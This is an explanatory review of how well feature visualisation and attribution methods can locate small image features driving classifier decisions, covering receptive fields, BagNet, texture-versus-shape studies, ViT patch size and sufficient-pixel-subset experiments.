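# Can feature visualisation and attribution methods resolve the small image features that drive a network's decisions?

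## What do these methods show, and what does resolution mean for them?

An image classifier takes an image's pixels and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which learn millions of numerical weights from labelled examples, so no person writes down the rule that separates one class from another. Feature visualisation and attribution are two families of methods for partly recovering that rule, and both produce pictures. A feature visualisation is an artificial image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. An attribution map is a heatmap over one real photograph, with a score showing how important each part is to one output.

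These methods try to recover features, which are patterns in the image that change the network's output or the activity of some part of it. A feature can be small. For example, two bird species might look alike except for a red spot on the throat, and that spot might decide which species the network names. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, a spot 10 pixels wide covers about 100 of the 50,176 pixels, or 0.2%. Whether feature visualisation or attribution could show the spot depends on how the network processes the photograph and on what "resolution" means for pictures of this sort.

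### From pixels to logits

With three colour values per pixel, the photograph enters the network as 150,528 numbers. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes them through a series of layers made of small filters. A filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3, that slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the results into one number. The numbers from all positions form a map, called a channel, of where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer's filters slide over these channels. The maps shrink on the way through because some layers move their filters two or more pixels at a time (the step size is the stride), and others keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. According to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, the first layers usually respond to edges and simple textures, later ones to more complex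 textures and patterns, and the last ones to objects and parts of objects.

The end of the network combines these channels into one raw score per class, the logit. A final step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) points out that the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall, which is why explanation methods often work on the logit instead. In the bird example, an explanation of the red-throated species' probability could actually show why the network rejected the plain-throated one.

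A vision transformer (ViT) starts differently, by cutting the image into square patches. In the design from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), an image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches, each P pixels wide. With 16-pixel patches, the bird photograph becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. The network multiplies the 768 colour values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, the token, and adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. It also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch. In each layer, every token takes a weighted sum of the contents of all the tokens, with weights that depend on how well each pair matches (self-attention). A small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer (the twelfth in the base model), the ViT computes the logits from the class token alone.

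The first step preserves detail finer than a patch, since all 768 values go into the token, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the learned matrix resembles a set of basic patterns for the fine structure inside a patch. After that, though, the network has no separate token for anything smaller than a patch. A spot 10 pixels wide would lie wholly within one 16-pixel patch in only about a fifth of its possible positions. In the rest, it would be split between two or four tokens.

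### How much of the image reaches a unit

The word unit will mean one neuron, which is a single number at one position in one channel, or else a whole channel. The receptive field of a neuron is the region of the image that can influence it. In a CNN this follows from the filter sizes and strides. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width for a plain stack of layers:

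r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ ⋯ sₗ₋₁

where kₗ is the filter width in layer l and the s terms are the strides of the layers before it. Three 3-by-3 layers with stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. If the first of them has stride 2, the sum becomes 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11. Deep networks reach large values quickly. Araujo and colleagues calculate 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101, three standard CNNs. In the two ResNets, then, a neuron in the middle of the last convolutional layer can in principle draw on the whole bird photograph.

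In practice, a neuron draws on much less than its full theoretical receptive field, or at least draws on it very unevenly. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured influence by the derivative of a neuron's value with respect to each input pixel, which is how much the value changes when the pixel changes slightly. They explain the unevenness by counting the paths from each pixel to the output. In one dimension, ten layers of two-pixel-wide filters with all weights equal to one give a receptive field 11 pixels wide. The number of paths from each pixel is a binomial coefficient, so the middle pixel has 252 paths, each end pixel has one, and the middle five pixels have 89% of the total. As layers are added, this profile approaches a Gaussian. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while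 the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so deeper networks use a smaller share of their theoretical field.

The proof covers linear networks under simplifying assumptions about the weights, but trained networks behave in roughly the same way. Luo and colleagues trained a network on street scenes whose top units had a theoretical receptive field of 505 pixels. The effective receptive field, the region with a noticeable effect on those units, was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) describes the theoretical field as a square and the effective one as a two-dimensional Gaussian.

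The effective field has no single size, because a bell curve has no edge. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports that, for ResNet-101 and images 1,024 pixels wide, a central square 103 pixels wide contains 20% of the total influence, while 99% takes up 23.4% of the area, which as a square would be about 495 pixels wide. Both widths are many times that of the spot.

For newer networks, the type of architecture is a poor guide to the width of the effective field. *UniConvNet* (Wang and Xi, 2025) still describes ResNet-101 as having a small effective field, with influence falling off from the centre, but CNNs with larger filters spread influence much more widely. In the 2022 comparison, a network with filters up to 31 pixels wide needed 98.6% of the area to reach the same 99%. Transformers vary too. *MFil-Mamba* (2026) shows a highly localised field for ResNet-50, an image-wide field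 with a strong centre for DeiT-S (a small ViT), and a local one for Swin-T, a transformer that restricts attention to windows. These last comparisons are mostly pictures judged by eye, in papers that propose their own architectures, so they are better evidence that fields vary than of their exact sizes.

Self-attention in a ViT can connect any two patches even in the first layer, so the theoretical receptive field is the whole image from that layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in the lowest layers, some attention heads (parallel copies of the operation within a layer) do spread over most of the image, while others stay close to their own patch. But *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) found that a token depends mainly on its own patch and only slightly on the rest, though the dependence is more spread out in larger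 models. This is probably partly because a shortcut adds each layer's input to its output, which carries the token's old content along. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) measured receptive fields before and after this step and found that, in the later attention layers, a token's own patch dominated only after the addition.

### Two families of methods

Simonyan and colleagues presented a feature visualisation method and an attribution method together. Both use the derivative of a class logit with respect to every pixel, which makes the difference between the two families easy to see.

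To make a class image, researchers start with a blank picture and change its pixels step by step to raise the logit for that class. The process uses no photograph, and the result represents the class as a whole. To make a saliency map, they take one photograph, compute the derivative of the logit with respect to the pixels once, and plot its size at each pixel. If the network were linear, the logit would be a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights would measure exactly how much each pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given photograph a linear formula approximates it, and the derivatives are the weights of that formula.

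The formula holds only for slight changes of colour, so it need not predict what would happen if a red spot were removed, which is a large change. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers, makes the general point that a gradient measures local sensitivity, which is not necessarily causal contribution. The review covers a different type of attribution, the class activation map, which is made by adding up the channels of a late layer, each weighted by its importance for the class, and enlarging the result to the size of the photograph.

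*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, uses "feature visualization" to mean generating examples of what a network, or a part of it, responds to. It uses "attribution" to mean studying which part of an example is responsible for a response, and notes that some authors had called this feature visualization too. Real photographs that activate a unit are easy to find, but they often contain several things that occur together, whereas an optimised image need contain only what drives the unit. *Learned Features* gives the example of a channel whose most activating photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball, so nobody can tell from them whether the dog, the ball or both matter.

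For the bird, a visualisation of the species logit might contain red blobs among beaks and feathers. This would suggest that red spots generally raise the score, but it wouldn't show that the spot in this photograph did. An attribution map might highlight the throat, but it wouldn't show whether the colour, the outline or the texture of the feathers there mattered.

### What resolution means

For these pictures "resolution" covers at least three properties, and a method can be fine in one and coarse in another.

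Grid spacing is the distance between neighbouring scores as the method computes them, before any enlargement. The grid is the method's native resolution. The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues has a score for every pixel. A map from the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has one every 32 pixels, which gives 7 by 7 scores for the whole photograph. The red spot covers about a tenth of one cell's area. Software usually enlarges such a map by interpolation (upsampling), which makes it look smooth but adds no information.

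Field width is the width of the image region that feeds each score, and it does not follow from the spacing between scores. One network that Luo and colleagues trained on images only 32 pixels wide had no downsampling, so its top layer had a value for every pixel, yet each value had a theoretical receptive field 74 pixels wide. Neighbouring values on such a dense grid depend on almost the same pixels. When the field is wide, the size of a score over the bird's throat may depend on something on the wing.

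Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image, and a method's frequency range is the span of spatial frequencies it lets through. A spot 10 pixels wide is roughly half of a 20-pixel cycle, which corresponds to a frequency of about 11 cycles across the photograph. Its sharp edge and any texture inside it need higher frequencies, up to the limit of 112 cycles, where light and dark pixels alternate. Enough blurring makes the spot indistinguishable from the throat in a heatmap, even though the map still has a value for every pixel. The problem is most acute for feature visualisation. Its images have as many pixels as the network's input, so grid spacing doesn't limit them, but *Feature Visualization* notes that penalties against high-frequency noise also discourage real fine features such as edges.

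Resolution also depends on the unit being visualised, which can be a single neuron or something coarser, such as a channel, a whole layer or a class logit. Visualising each neuron would give the most information, according to *Learned Features*, but networks often contain millions of neurons, and even Inception V1, an older CNN, has more than 5,000 channels. Coarser units mix features together, and Simonyan and colleagues observed that their class images combined several aspects of a class's appearance in a single picture. A visualisation can therefore be sharp to the pixel and still not separate the red spot from the beak, if the unit responds to both.

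### What a satisfactory explanation would have to show

An explanation of the bird photograph should locate the deciding detail to within roughly its own width. A glow over the head and breast would be accurate but too coarse to single out the spot. The explanation should also identify the detail, for example as a red patch rather than a dark outline or a change in plumage texture. And it should establish that the network used the detail, since a spot that is plainly visible to a person may play no part in the computation.

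The usual measures of quality distinguish localisation from faithfulness. Eshghi and colleagues define localisation as how well the highlighted evidence matches a box, an outline or an expert's marking, and faithfulness as whether that evidence is truly important to the output. The two can conflict when the feature is small. Simonyan and colleagues entered their saliency maps in a competition for locating whole objects. They worried that a map might highlight only the most discriminative part of an object, so they used colour-based segmentation to extend it over the rest. This was sensible for locating whole objects, but when the aim is to find the small feature that drives a decision, the extension would obscure it.

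Only an intervention can provide evidence that the network uses the spot. One could paint over the spot in the colour of the surrounding feathers and run the network again. If the logit of the red-throated species falls below that of its rival, and painting over an equal area of the breast has no such effect, the spot very likely mattered, provided that the paint has not introduced a new feature. Turning the spot blue without changing its outline would help separate the effect of colour from that of shape.

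## How large are the image features that classifiers rely on?

Painting over one spot tests one feature in one photograph. To learn how large such features are in general, researchers limit how much of an image a network can process at once, or cut its images into pieces, and measure how accurate the network remains. Most of them use ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They usually report top-1 accuracy, the share of test photographs for which the true class has the highest logit, and top-5 accuracy, the share for which it has one of the five highest.

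### A network that sees only small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, a classifier in which no feature can be wider than a chosen number of pixels, q. Brendel and Bethge started from ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which combine only the channels at a single position. Each 1-by-1 filter adds kₗ − 1 = 0 pixels in the receptive field formula. This shrinks the receptive field of the last convolutional layer from 483 pixels to 9, 17 or 33, depending on the version.

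BagNet computes 2,048 numbers for each q-by-q patch. For each class, a linear classifier computes the patch's score as a weighted sum of these numbers. The network averages each class's scores over all the patches, which overlap, to get that class's logit. A patch's scores depend only on what is inside the patch, and its position doesn't affect the average.

Patches 17 pixels wide were enough for 80.5% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, about the level of AlexNet, an early deep CNN. Patches 33 pixels wide gave 87.6%. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) measured 70.0% for patches 9 pixels wide and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Before deep learning, the best classifiers that counted local patterns and ignored their positions reached about 75%.

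The patch scores for one class form a heatmap. The logit is the average of this map, so the map is part of the computation rather than an estimate of importance. It is still blurred by up to the width of a patch. A red spot 10 pixels wide would influence the score of every patch that overlaps it, so it would affect scores over an area 42 pixels across in BagNet-33 and 18 pixels across in BagNet-9.

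Brendel and Bethge also searched the test photographs for the patches with the highest scores for each class. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to pose holding the fish. For the class "groom", they showed the place where the suit meets the neck. The patches also made some errors easy to understand. BagNet-33 and VGG-16 both misclassified a photograph of a cleaver. BagNet-33 labelled it a Granny Smith apple, and its highest-scoring patches for that class were the edges of pieces of cucumber.

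### Do ordinary networks add up small patches too?

BagNet's success does not show how an ordinary network works, so Brendel and Bethge first compared its logits with those of VGG-16. The correlation was 0.70 when BagNet used 9-pixel patches, 0.79 with 17-pixel patches and 0.88 with 33-pixel patches. They treated this as only a first hint, which is reasonable because any two networks that classify well will tend to give high scores to the same classes.

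A more direct test used texturised images. An algorithm generates a new image that produces the same overall statistics of hidden-layer activity as the original photograph, with no constraint on where anything appears. The result looks like a scrambled version of the photograph. People find many of these images hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The algorithm does not work for ResNets or DenseNets (another family of deep CNNs), so the result applies to only one fairly old type of network. It may also overstate how well such networks recognise scrambled images, because the algorithm preserves statistics that these networks compute.

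Brendel and Bethge then tested whether distant parts of an image interact. If a network simply adds up local evidence, the effect of hiding several parts at once should equal the sum of the effects of hiding each part alone:

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σᵢ δᵢ) = Σᵢ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

Here ℓ is the logit, x is the photograph and each δᵢ is a change that hides one part. Suppose covering the bird's red spot lowers the logit by 3 and covering a wing bar lowers it by 2. In a network that adds up evidence, covering both would lower the logit by 5. In a network that required both parts together, covering either one might lower the logit as much as covering both. The equation holds exactly for BagNet if the hidden parts are more than q pixels apart.

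For other networks, they divided each photograph into squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, which hid about a quarter of the image. They measured how closely the two sides of the equation correlated. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more, so the evidence that they work like BagNet is weaker.

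The same trend appeared when they used BagNet's heatmaps to choose what to hide from other networks. Masking the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels that scored highest in BagNet-17's heatmaps, about 13% of the photograph, reduced the average probability of the leading class to 0.15 for VGG-16, 0.26 for ResNet-50 and 0.37 for ResNet-152. Choosing the squares with ResNet-50's own gradient-based saliency maps reduced its probability only to 0.53. Ordinary networks evidently depend on many of the same places as BagNet, though they could still combine the information there differently.

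Madala, Chandrasekaran and Bunk (2022), in *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches*, restricted the training images rather than the architecture. They trained standard ResNets on random square crops, each with the label of the whole photograph, and at test time averaged the logits over all crops. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 66.5% top-1 accuracy with 64-pixel crops, 72.4% with 96-pixel crops and 74.7% with 128-pixel crops, compared with 78.4% with full images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and images 32 pixels wide, a smaller ResNet reached 84.2% with 8-pixel crops and 66.7% with 4-pixel crops.

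Madala and colleagues concluded that CNNs in general learn the labels of patches. Their evidence about networks trained on whole images is that the heatmaps look much like those of networks trained on crops. But they made both sets of heatmaps by feeding the networks isolated 32-pixel patches, so the heatmaps don't show how a network treats the same patch inside a photograph.

### The dispute over texture and shape

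The best-known claim about the local evidence CNNs use comes from Geirhos and colleagues, including Brendel and Bethge, who argued that CNNs trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. They used style transfer, which gives one image the texture of another, to make 1,280 "cue conflict" images, such as one with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They showed these images to people and to four CNNs trained on ImageNet, and counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The share of these answers that matched the shape, called the shape bias, was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

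Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a texture need not be small. By this definition, a picture of many bottles side by side is a texture. Another of their experiments connects texture with size. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that local texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on these images reached 79.0% top-5 accuracy, compared with 48.9% for BagNet-33 and 10.0% for BagNet-9. The retrained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%. The ordinary architecture can therefore use wider structure, and whether it does so depends partly on the training images.

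*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raised three objections to the cue conflict experiment. First, style transfer carries over colour and bits of contour along with the texture, so an answer that matches the "texture" class may not be based on texture. Second, style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, so a CNN that collects evidence from the whole image gets more evidence for the texture class than for the shape class. Third, people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. A more general problem is that a network might follow one cue in a conflict because it is more conspicuous, but still depend mainly on another in ordinary photographs.

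Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one kind of information at a time and measured what share of the original accuracy remained. To suppress global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid of tiles and shuffled them. To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose tiles were about 37 pixels wide. To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations in brightness and colour but largely spares strong edges. To suppress colour, they converted the photograph to grey. The test used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people did the same task, seeing each image for a fifth of a second and choosing from a list of words.

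| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (recent CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Swin (transformer) | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
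| CLIP ViT (trained on captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy with texture suppressed and only 28% with local shape suppressed, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends mainly on local shape. However, the test suppressed texture less than it suppressed shape. By their measurements, a bilateral filter of nearly the same strength as the one in the test left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removes shape might well have lowered accuracy further.

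They also chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, which are probably easier than most. When they repeated the test over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. In 88% of classes, more was kept without texture than without local shape. The exceptions included zebra, corn and stone wall, which seem texture-like.

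Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many cue conflict images are hard to recognise. When CNNs could choose from all the ImageNet classes, they named the right shape in 4% of cases and the right texture in 21%. The shape bias does not reflect these low accuracies because it is a ratio. A network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%.

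Kim and colleagues therefore made separate shape images and texture images, and scored each network by how high it ranked the right class. The texture share for ResNet-50 was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue conflict images. The new value may be close to one half partly because they chose ten classes with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures. Still, results from two quite different methods now count against a strong texture bias in the standard ResNet-50.

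Whether a CNN relies on shape or texture matters less for feature size than the papers' titles suggest. The outline of a beak (a shape) and the plumage beside it (a texture) can both fit into 30 pixels. Kim and colleagues explicitly include small distinctive parts in their definition of shape, so a CNN that relies on shape in their sense may still be using local evidence.

### Why a shuffle hurts when small patches suffice

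However, the 28% figure seems to contradict the BagNet results. BagNet-33 classifies well using patches no more than 33 pixels wide. A 6-by-6 shuffle leaves the inside of each 37-pixel-wide tile intact, yet the standard ResNet-50 fails on the shuffled photographs.

One reason is that the two results concern different networks. BagNet shows that small patches contain enough information to classify most ImageNet photographs, and that a network can be trained to extract it when it has only those patches to use. It doesn't follow that a ResNet-50 trained on whole photographs uses only small patches. It might, for example, learn to give a beak more weight when there is a wing 80 pixels away. If such combinations reduce its errors during training, it will tend to keep using them, and its accuracy will then fall when the tiles are moved, even though another network could classify the photographs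 without them.

The other reason is that shuffling also damages small features. A 10-pixel spot would lie wholly inside one 37-pixel tile in only a little over half of its possible positions, and a 20-pixel feature in about a quarter. Only about 2% of BagNet-33's 33-pixel patches would fall wholly within a tile, and the rest would contain a seam, so it could fail this test while relying on nothing wider than 33 pixels. A BagNet's score would show how much of the damage has nothing to do with distant parts, but Burgert and colleagues did not include one among their networks. Brendel and Bethge used texturised images because receptive fields overlap, which makes it hard to scramble a photograph without changing its local patterns.

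The seams are also false edges, which a network may respond to as if they were real contours. Burgert and colleagues tested this by copying two-pixel-wide strips along the seams of a shuffled photograph and laying them over the original. With an 8-by-8 grid (28-pixel tiles), the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the strips alone and 7% with the full shuffle. They correctly conclude that false edges do not explain the whole effect, but the strips alone produced roughly half of this network's drop in score.

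For the ResNet-50 with modern training, the scores were 55% and 34%, so the strips accounted for about two-thirds of the loss. For ConvNeXtV2, the scores were 91% and 35%, so they accounted for about a seventh. The control is imperfect because the strips also cover about 12% of the photograph, and Burgert and colleagues did not run it for the 6-by-6 grid. Even so, the 28% probably overstates how much the standard ResNet-50 depends on structure wider than a tile.

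The modern ResNet-50 lost almost as much to the 8-by-8 strips as the standard one, even though its training included pasting rectangles from one photograph into another. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that shuffling resembles this kind of training, which might therefore have been expected to remove the problem.

The two lines of work suggest that a standard ResNet-50 gets much of its evidence from features tens of pixels wide. It keeps 83% of its accuracy with tiles of about 75 pixels, and the crop-trained networks of Madala and colleagues reach 85% of full accuracy with 64-pixel crops. This estimate is for typical photographs, and some decisions will depend on a much smaller detail or on the arrangement of a whole object.

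### Vision transformers and large pretrained models

In the shuffling test, the ViT does about as well as the ResNet-50 with modern training, even though the ViT's receptive field covers the whole image. CLIP's ViT, which learned to match images with captions, does about as well as people. A high score could mean that a network ignores the arrangement of parts, so that only the seams between the shuffled pieces affect it, or that it processes arrangement well enough to recognise the object despite the shuffle.

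Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested networks on pairs of pictures that differ only in how their parts are arranged. They used an image generator to make each pair from the same 16 tiles, so that one arrangement shows, for example, a wolf and the other an elephant. A network gets credit only if it classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

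ResNet-50 scored 16.7% and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%. A ViT of the same size from SigLIP, a family of models trained on images with text, scored 77.8%, although the two ViTs have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, which suggests that the joins between tiles do not reveal the answer. Doshi and colleagues also examined DINOv2, a ViT trained on images without labels, which scored 61.1%. DINOv2's score fell sharply when they allowed each patch in a middle layer to draw only on patches one or two steps away, but changed little when they allowed each patch to draw only on patches farther away than that. The ViT trained on labels depended less on distant patches.

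These scores are all close to multiples of 1/72, so a single pair is probably worth about 1.4 percentage points, and small differences between networks mean little. The pictures are painted in black on grey, without the fur or feathers that a CNN could use in a photograph, so the test measures whether a network can use arrangement when it has to. Models trained on images and text do well both here and on shuffled photographs, which suggests that they can use small pieces or overall layout as needed. Kim and colleagues similarly found that OpenCLIP models (open versions of CLIP) and DINOv2 prefer shape, but that sensitivity to shape and sensitivity to texture both rise with accuracy. Large-scale pretraining seems to lead networks to use wide structure as well as fine detail.

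Shrinking a transformer's input patches should show how fine that detail is. In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that ImageNet accuracy rises steadily as patches get smaller. DeiT-Base, a ViT with a training recipe suited to smaller datasets, went from 81.8% to 83.5% when the patches shrank from 16 pixels to 8. To test even smaller patches, they used Adventurer, a network whose compute grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. It reached 82.6% with 16-pixel patches, 83.9% with 8, 84.3% with 4 and 84.6% with single pixels, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the first halving.

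Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to keeping information that larger patches destroy. *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (2026) also describes the division into patches as compression, which is stronger when patches are large and tokens are short. But each token in a base-sized ViT has 768 numbers, enough to hold every colour value of a 16-pixel patch. Smaller patches also give the network far more tokens to compute with, up to 50,176 instead of 196. A standard ViT's memory use rises so steeply as patches shrink that, according to *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026), memory runs out at patches of around 4 pixels unless the software handles attention more efficiently.

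A comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests that the extra tokens matter a good deal. On images of 64 by 64 pixels, DeiT-Base reached 68.2% with 16-pixel patches and 81.3% with single-pixel patches. The second figure is close to the 81.8% it reached on full-sized images with 16-pixel patches, even though the small images can carry at most 32 cycles across, against 112 at full size. So for ImageNet as a whole, either the finest detail contributes little or additional computation can largely make up for its absence. Adventurer, using single-pixel patches at both sizes, scored 3.7 points higher on the full-sized images than on the small ones, and part of that gain must come from having twelve times as many tokens.

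Networks trained on other kinds of image can depend more on fine detail. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite photographs lost much more accuracy when texture was smoothed than networks trained on everyday photographs did. Networks trained on medical images depended most on colour, with large differences between datasets. Averages over ImageNet can also hide what happens in individual classes. In an image 64 pixels wide, the bird's red spot would be about 3 pixels across, and a network could lose the ability to tell the two species apart with almost no change in its accuracy over 1,000 classes.

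## Can a network decide from pixels that mean nothing to a person?

The patches that BagNet scored highest, such as the fingers around a tench, usually made sense to a person who looked at them. But a network might also rely on pixels that mean nothing to a person. Some researchers look for such pixels by hiding most of a photograph and checking whether the network still recognises it. Others keep the whole photograph and add changes too faint for a person to notice.

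### Finding a sufficient set of pixels

A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the class probability at or above a threshold when a mask hides all the others. If f(x) is the probability that the network gives to its predicted class for a photograph x, and x_S is the same photograph with only the pixels in the set S left visible, the condition is

f(x_S) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used thresholds of 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.9 for ImageNet. They hid a pixel by replacing it with the average value over all images, which presumably gives a trained network the least information.

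The algorithm starts with the whole photograph and removes one pixel at a time. At each step, it hides each remaining pixel in turn, runs the network each time, and permanently removes the pixel whose loss lowers the probability least. After removing every pixel, it restores them in reverse order until the probability reaches the threshold. Because it chooses each removal without considering later ones, the resulting subset is small but not necessarily the smallest possible.

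An image may contain more than one sufficient subset of pixels. The same four researchers had introduced the method in *What made you do this?* (2018), where they repeated the search on the leftover pixels. This produces subsets that share no pixels, each sufficient by itself.

Backward selection takes about half a million runs of the network for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, and would take about 4 billion for an ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. Carter and colleagues therefore wrote a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS. It estimates the effect of hiding each pixel by computing the derivative of the probability with respect to the mask, removes the 100 pixels that seem to matter least, and repeats. This takes only about 900 derivative computations per photograph. The algorithm still checks the final subset by running the network, so the subset is certain to be sufficient,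 though it may be larger than one from the slow search.

### Confident decisions from 5% of an image

On CIFAR-10, the pixel subsets that kept a network 99% confident covered an average of 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels, depending on the network. Carter and colleagues then kept 5% of every image, the 51 pixels that backward selection removed last. A ResNet18 trained on whole images classified 94.8% of these correctly, compared with 95.2% of whole images. With 51 pixels chosen at random, it did no better than guessing.

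Four people tried to classify 100 of the masked images. They got 19.2% right when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues call the networks' behaviour overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to a person.

On ImageNet, the CNN Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of a photograph's pixels to stay 90% confident. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40.0% for English foxhounds. In one photograph of a pizza, the pixels it needed were mostly on the plate and the table. In a sample of 1,000 photographs, these pixels clustered near the image border, and Carter and colleagues concluded that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

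The border result is weaker than it looks, because the location of a subset depends partly on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version also produced subsets near the edges, while the slow version mostly did not. The exception was ResNet20, for which the slow version favoured the bottom border because of the way the algorithm broke ties. When Carter and colleagues broke ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre. They correctly reply that every subset is sufficient wherever it lies. But if a photograph has many sufficient subsets, a cluster at the border may reflect which ones the algorithm tends to find, and be little evidence of where the network gets its information in the intact photograph.

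Carter and colleagues also tested whether the subsets contain real regularities of the dataset or merely expose one network's overconfidence. They trained new networks on masked training images and evaluated them on masked test images. A new ResNet18 reached 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the pixels. On ImageNet, a new Inception v3 reached 71.4% top-1 accuracy with 10% of the pixels, compared with 77.2% for whole photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy fell further, from 76.1% to 65.7%. They concluded that the subsets contain valid statistical signals that networks can learn to exploit.

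However, networks that had trained on whole images classified one another's subsets poorly. One ResNet18 classified its subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, scored 25.8%, ResNet20 scored 29.2% and VGG16 scored 27.5%. Carter and colleagues infer that the data contain many different usable patterns and that each network learns its own. But the other networks did only slightly better than the four people, so the pixels may be of little use to people or to any network except the one that chose them.

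### How the choice of pixels can give away the class

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines explanation methods that train two networks together. A selector picks the important pixels in each image, and a predictor names the class from those pixels alone. On the MNIST handwritten digits, one such method reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer for the predictor in its choice of pixel.

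To detect this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on randomly masked images. The masks are unrelated to the class, so the evaluator cannot learn a code from them. Its accuracy on the single selected pixels was 11.4%, about chance. Carter and colleagues tested their method by training a new network on pixels selected from each image. Jethani and colleagues pointed out that this kind of test can miss the problem, since the new network can learn the code.

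Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, worked out when a selection is free of such leakage. The probability of making a selection may depend only on the values it reveals, and never on the label or on the hidden values. They give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, whose sum is the label:

| Inputs | What the selector reveals | Label |
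|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | first input is 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | second input is 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | second input is 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | nothing | 0 |

The selector reveals at most one input, but anyone who knows its policy can work out the label every time. Nobody could do this from a single input if the choice of input didn't itself signal the label.

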